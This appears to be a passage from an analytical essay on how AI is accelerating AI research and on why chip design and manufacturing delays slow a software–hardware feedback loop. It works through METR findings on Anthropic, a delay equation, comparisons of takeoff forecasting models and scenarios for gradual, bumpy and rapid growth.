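AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) A model's capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only the algorithms improved faster, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally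 and the computing power for experiments grows only at its old rate, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about computing power. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs doubled relative to their old trends, progress would double, but the extra labor would account for only a little over half of the increase. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

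METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't establish how much compute went to experiments. Anthropic bought a lot more computing power this year. Epoch AI cites reports that this spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, although some of it went to serving a rapidly growing number of customers. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the extra experiments were large enough to have that much effect.

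The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in a recent post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit later. This explanation fits the timing well and would mean that AI assistance mattered much less than METR thinks. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but it can't publish that evidence.

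All three explanations depend on software or on more computing power for experiments, and none requires better chip designs. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, some of which contain parts that AI designed or arranged. It was already using such chips in 2024 and 2025, so they could explain an acceleration only if AI had suddenly begun to contribute much more to each new design. A chip also takes at least 48 weeks to go from tape-out to full volume. Any chip that Anthropic was receiving in full volume by October 2026 therefore taped out by about November 2025, and its designers worked with AI systems from 2025 or earlier.

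Even if AI did contribute, the gain would have been tiny. If AI had made each of Anthropic's new chips 2% faster while the company's computing power was growing fourfold a year, ordinary growth would have added as much in about five days.

The AI models that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 will affect hardware later. If a chip team had started a new design using these models in October 2025 and worked as fast as OpenAI did on Jalapeño, it would have reached tape-out in October 2026. Customers would receive the chips in volume between June 2027 and May 2028.

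Events so far fit the expected order, with software gains arriving first. They are much better evidence that chip gains take longer to deploy than that AI is better at software research, because the longer delay would put software first even if AI were equally good at both. Jalapeño took half to two-thirds of the usual time to design, so chip design may have sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, close to METR's estimate for software, although AI was only one of the reasons. If AI already helps chip designers nearly as much as software researchers, most of the gap between software and chip gains comes from manufacturing.

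Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. If the finding is right, the next year's AI-driven gains will again come mainly from software, because the chips that could arrive in that time are already in or near production.

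### Who gains influence at each stage

The order matters politically because different companies and countries control what each stage needs. Forethought argues that rapid software gains would give the most power to whoever has the best algorithms and the most AI chips when the gains begin. Most of those chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States. If the gains were large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead.

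Chip-technology gains would spread influence more widely. Owners of chips and algorithms would still have direct control, but they would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chip-production gains would spread influence further, to countries that can expand their industry quickly. Forethought names China and the Gulf states, and thinks authoritarian governments may have an advantage at this stage because they can approve and build large projects faster.

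The companies that develop AI algorithms often do not own the chips they run on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which compete with them, and Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 depends on a direct rival. Early software gains would therefore strengthen cloud companies as well as AI developers. Google would be in an unusually strong position because it has its own chips and frontier models.

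Suppliers also have influence already, because their products are scarce and they can choose whom to serve first. But they can't use it quickly. If TSMC stopped accepting a customer's orders, the chips in that customer's data centers would keep running, and finished chips would keep arriving for weeks or months. A cloud company, by contrast, could take away a customer's computing power on the day the rental contract ran out.

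## How the delays slow a feedback loop between AI and chips

AI systems help engineers design chips, and better chips make better AI possible, which can help design the next chips. If a single AI-designed chip reaches data centers a year late, its users only get the benefit a year later. But when every chip takes a year to arrive, the AI that designs each generation has weaker hardware than it otherwise would. Its designs are a little worse, and so is the AI that later runs on those chips. This loss builds up with each generation, so AI and chips improve at a slower rate.

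### A delay inside the loop

A simple equation shows how large this effect could be, though it is only an illustration. Let C stand for AI capability. Suppose that newly arriving chips raise C in proportion to the capability of the AI that designed them, L years earlier:

yearly increase in C = r × (C as it was L years ago)

Here r measures how strongly AI improves the hardware it runs on. If C grows at a steady rate λ, its level L years ago was e^(−λL) times its present level, so

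λ = r × e^(−λL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth leaves a design further out of date by the time the chips arrive. The table gives the solutions when r is 1 per year.

| Delay (L) | Growth rate (λ) | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 22,000-fold |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 0.8 years | 3,500-fold |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 290-fold |
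| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 71-fold |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 33-fold |

A one-year delay inside the loop reduces ten-year growth to 290-fold. If the delay only postponed growth, capability after ten years would be about 8,100 times the starting level, the same as after nine years without the delay.

More capable AI makes up for the delay only slowly. With a one-year delay, raising r from 1 to 10 roughly triples the growth rate, from 0.57 to 1.7, and raising r from 10 to 100 only doubles it, to 3.4. The growth rate still has no fixed ceiling, because each generation in the loop can be much better than the last, even though production time limits how soon any single chip can arrive.

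Shortening the delay becomes more valuable as the delay gets longer. With a one-year delay and r at 1, doubling r raises the growth rate by 50%, while halving the delay raises it by 24%. With a three-year delay, either change raises it by a little under 40%.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation has only one loop, but AI also improves software, with a much shorter delay. Suppose r is 0.5 for both software and chips, so that they would contribute equally without delays. If software improvements take three months to reach users and chip improvements take two years, the combined growth rate is 0.59, and software supplies 74% of it. If both loops become four times as strong, the growth rate rises to about 1.5 and software supplies 93%. AI-designed chips contribute less when AI improves faster, because older AI designed the chips now arriving. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion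 without an equation.

Turnover adds to the delay because, at current growth rates, new chips take about nine months to provide half of the world's AI computing power. Adding those nine months to a one-year delay would lower the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.45. This correction is rough because some new chips help immediately.

The equation also assumes that improvements get harder to find exactly as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Growth slows over time if they get harder faster than that, and accelerates if they get harder more slowly. In an extreme case without any delay, each doubling might take half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. A fixed delay rules this out, because everything that arrives in the next L years comes from designs that already exist.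 Growth can still accelerate enormously, but only as each new round of chips arrives.

### How forecasting models treat the delay

In 2023, Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of these loops for the *Takeoff speeds report*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by how much people earned from it in 2020. He first estimated how far capabilities had to improve during takeoff, then simulated software research, hardware research and spending on training to estimate the average speed of that improvement. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

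The model's hardware delay parameter defaults to one year. Davidson explained that this covers the time before a better chip goes on sale, averaged over improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. The model has no separate parameter for how long the chip takes to spread, but in the simulation, producing enough copies to matter relative to the world's existing computing power still took months or years. Davidson agreed that the delay could be much longer if equipment makers had to build new factories too. By 2026 figures, one year is reasonable for a new design on an existing production line but far too short for a new fab.

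Davidson expected a longer delay to make software more important relative to hardware. In a three-year takeoff with a one-year delay, hardware improvements found in the final year come too late to affect the outcome. With a two-year delay, so do those found in the final two years. The delay also stays fixed throughout a simulation, although advanced AI would have an obvious reason to try to shorten it.

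The dates from 2023 are now largely outdated. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson's original settings put AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and Davidson's model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, has no delay between design and delivery. Its equation for the world's stock of computing power is

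yearly change in stock = investment in new hardware × hardware efficiency − 30% of the existing stock

The equation uses current values for both investment and efficiency, so it assumes that new chips contain a better design as soon as researchers find it. It otherwise resembles Solow's vintage model, since a rise in hardware efficiency improves only newly purchased chips.

*GATE* slows hardware growth by making rapid expansion expensive. One parameter, the adjustment timescale, defaults to two years and ranges from one to four. Epoch AI based it on a study of 635 fab projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. A second parameter sets how steeply costs rise when companies expand faster than the adjustment timescale.

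The timescale has a large effect at the start of a simulation. The default starting values include $200 billion a year of spending and enough computing power for 10^28 operations a year. With these values and the default timescale, the published formula gives yearly additions equal to 128% of the existing stock. A one-year timescale raises this to 200%, and a four-year timescale lowers it to 81%. Later effects are harder to calculate by hand because spending in the model responds to costs.

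The formula also probably understates the benefit of better chips. If hardware efficiency doubled at the start and spending stayed the same, additions would rise from 128% of the stock to only 162%, because the extra cost depends on how much computing power companies add rather than on how many chips they make. In a real fab, a design twice as good can double the computing power from the same wafers. Better designs also help too early in *GATE*, so the two errors partly offset each other.

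AI Futures Project leaves AI's effect on hardware out of its model. Computing power grows over time in the model, but the forecasters set that growth themselves. Eli Lifland, one of them, therefore adjusted the results by hand. The forecasters were estimating the time between AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Lifland raised the chance that this takes less than a year from 26% to 30%, and less than three years from 43% to 60%.

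Lifland gave two main reasons for the change. One was the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and the other was that companies might switch to research that needs less computing power. Lifland did not say how much each contributed, but the pattern is consistent with the chip delays. One year is barely enough to bring a finished design to full-volume production, so AI-designed hardware can do little to shorten a one-year takeoff. A three-year takeoff leaves time for at least one new generation of chips.

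The group has since added a software delay to the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a company has to complete a training run before it can benefit from better training software. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger change in the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In November they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027. The model's exact dates deserve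 little trust, however, because in August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

Leaving AI-designed hardware out of a forecast this near makes almost no difference. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July 2027 and finished a perfect chip design the same day, customers would receive the first chips in volume between about March 2028 and February 2029. The omission matters more for what happens afterward, particularly if software progress slows before those chips arrive.

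### Whether each loop would accelerate

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles performance. The improved AI can then supply more than enough extra effort for the next doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In models of this kind, a fixed delay slows the acceleration but does not change whether it occurs.

Forethought gives about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself. This figure is based on an estimate that each doubling of cognitive effort has produced about 1.2 doublings of software performance. The estimate's range of 0.4 to 3.6 extends well below the threshold of 1 for acceleration, so 50% seems about right.

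The historical figures for chips are much better. Each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. However, that research included laboratories and test equipment as well as engineers, and AI would add only the thinking. Forethought expects a lower return from thinking alone, but probably still more than one doubling of computing power per dollar for each doubling of thinking.

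The argument is simplest for chip production. If robots can build everything needed for more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which is a return of 1. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it again, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Forethought also estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

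| Loops in operation | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | 10^18 |
| All three | 90% | 10^23 with energy captured on Earth |

The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would increase chip production by another factor of 10^9. The current approach to making chips can improve chip technology by only a factor of about 100. The full million-fold gain would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information.

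The software figure depends on a comparison with people. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts would take 10^29 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 as a person learns. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow a gain of 10^5. The other factor of 10^7 is a guess about how far software could go beyond the brain. (The paper's summary gives the total as 10^13.)

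Epoch AI's researchers assume a much lower ceiling on software efficiency. It is 10^4 in *GATE*'s table of default values and 10^5 in the accompanying explanation. They call the number highly speculative and allow anything from 50 to 10^8, but even the top of that range is far below 10^12. For hardware, their default allows a 10^5 improvement in operations per dollar, close to Forethought's 10^6.

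Software gains might run out before better chips arrive. Suppose AI made software efficiency grow ten times as fast as its recent rate of about 3-fold a year. If efficiency could improve only 10^4-fold in total, the gains would run out in ten months, about as long as the quickest chips need to go from tape-out to full volume. If it could improve 10^12-fold, the gains would last two and a half years, long enough for the first AI-designed chips to arrive while software was still improving.

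### Gradual, bumpy and rapid growth

In the gradual scenario, one of three that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI must automate chip production for progress to accelerate, because advances in software and chip technology are not enough. Growth therefore starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and then speeds up. Because the physical limits are so far away, effective compute eventually doubles within months or less.

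The chip delays would be easiest to notice in the bumpy scenario. There, software improves very quickly but slows after a gain of about 1,000-fold, and the chip loops start later and rather slowly before becoming extremely fast. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, ordinary deliveries would raise computing power about 6-fold in the first two years. A design twice as good, used in every new chip after the first year, would multiply that by another 1.6. Both gains are small next to the 1,000-fold gain from software, but they would become the main source of progress once software slowed.

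In the rapid scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips so much that the chip loops start before software progress noticeably slows.

A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 days even over a full year. If the main gains came from new training runs and each run took three months, a company could complete only four that year, and each would have to bring a 32-fold improvement. In the delay equation, r would have to be about 440 per year, compared with 14 if there were no delay. Training runs would probably have to become much shorter, or most of the gain would have to come from fine-tuning and other changes that don't need a full run. The rapid scenario therefore needs shorter delays in software as well as in hardware.

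It also assumes that software gains last until the first AI-designed chips arrive. A finished design takes at least eight months to reach customers in volume, so a six-month surge in software progress would end before the chips designed during it arrived in volume. New chips would still arrive in the meantime, but people and weaker AI would have designed them before the surge.

Forethought points out that few people have studied the gradual and bumpy scenarios. In both, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry.

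### Whether a software surge would shorten the delays

AI speeds up the quickest kinds of work first, and Forethought expects the resulting progress to shorten the longer chip delays. If that is right, current delays are a poor guide to the delays after a surge.

To shorten the delays, AI that is good at improving AI would also have to be good at manufacturing. The skills overlap, since both involve running experiments and interpreting the results. But an AI company whose AI improved rapidly would not automatically gain the knowledge of engineers at TSMC and ASML. The manufacturers would have to share their data or use the AI themselves, and they would have to trust it with factories worth tens of billions of dollars.

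Much of the delay also needs to be avoidable, and a good part of it probably is. Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, and better checking could prevent many respins. AI could help with both by writing better fab schedules and finding more bugs before tape-out. These gains are disembodied, meaning they require no new machines, so a fab or design team could use them almost immediately.

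Forethought uses fruit flies to argue that the minimum time could be very short. A population of flies can double in days, and each new fly contains a small brain, so nature already makes computing hardware at that speed. Forethought admits that a fly's brain can't run different kinds of software as a chip can, and that flexible hardware might take longer to make. The example shows that physics allows fast production of some kind of computer, but it doesn't help much in estimating how soon anyone could build a factory that works that fast.

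The main objection is that experiments, construction and machine-building remain slow however good the designs are. Each round of test wafers for a new process takes weeks. AI could choose better experiments and run fewer of them, but some results would still be unexpected and require waiting for another batch. Building fabs and power plants also takes physical work that today's AI can't do by itself.

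New machines also face the delays they are meant to shorten. Suppose that in January 2028 an AI designed a machine that halved the time for processing wafers. If its maker and the foundries needed two years to build and install enough of these machines, about as long as a major fab upgrade takes now, chips made before 2030 would take as long to process as before. A factory that makes such machines faster would also have to be built with existing equipment. The first round of physical improvements therefore happens at close to the old speed, and only later rounds benefit fully.

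In the growth model behind Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited extra thinking raises economic output only about fourfold if technology and physical equipment stay the same. This limit comes from the model, not from measurement, and technology would change during a surge. But it describes the early part of a surge fairly well, when AI has produced many new ideas and nobody has yet built the equipment to use them.

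Larger projects may also lengthen the delays. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between starting a project and using it. These longer lead times moved the projected date for a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from around 2030, on the trend at the time, to about 2035. With r at 1, the delay equation gives a growth rate of 0.57 for a one-year delay, 0.43 for two years and 0.35 for three. AI would have to save a year with every tenfold expansion to keep the delay constant. The predicted slowdown had not begun by the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power at least tripled that year, compared with growth of about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate.

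AI can probably shorten some delays much sooner than others. Meeting Rapidus's targets for wafer processing would cut the fastest production lead time from 33 weeks to 20. In a loop with only that delay, the cut would raise the growth rate given by the equation from 0.66 to 0.75. A cut of that size is plausible within a few years, and better scheduling and checking could achieve part of it sooner. The three to five years it takes to build a new fab are harder to reduce, because the work includes pouring concrete, making thousands of precision parts and getting the machines to work together. A software surge that lasted less than two years would therefore depend almost entirely on factories that people had planned before it began.
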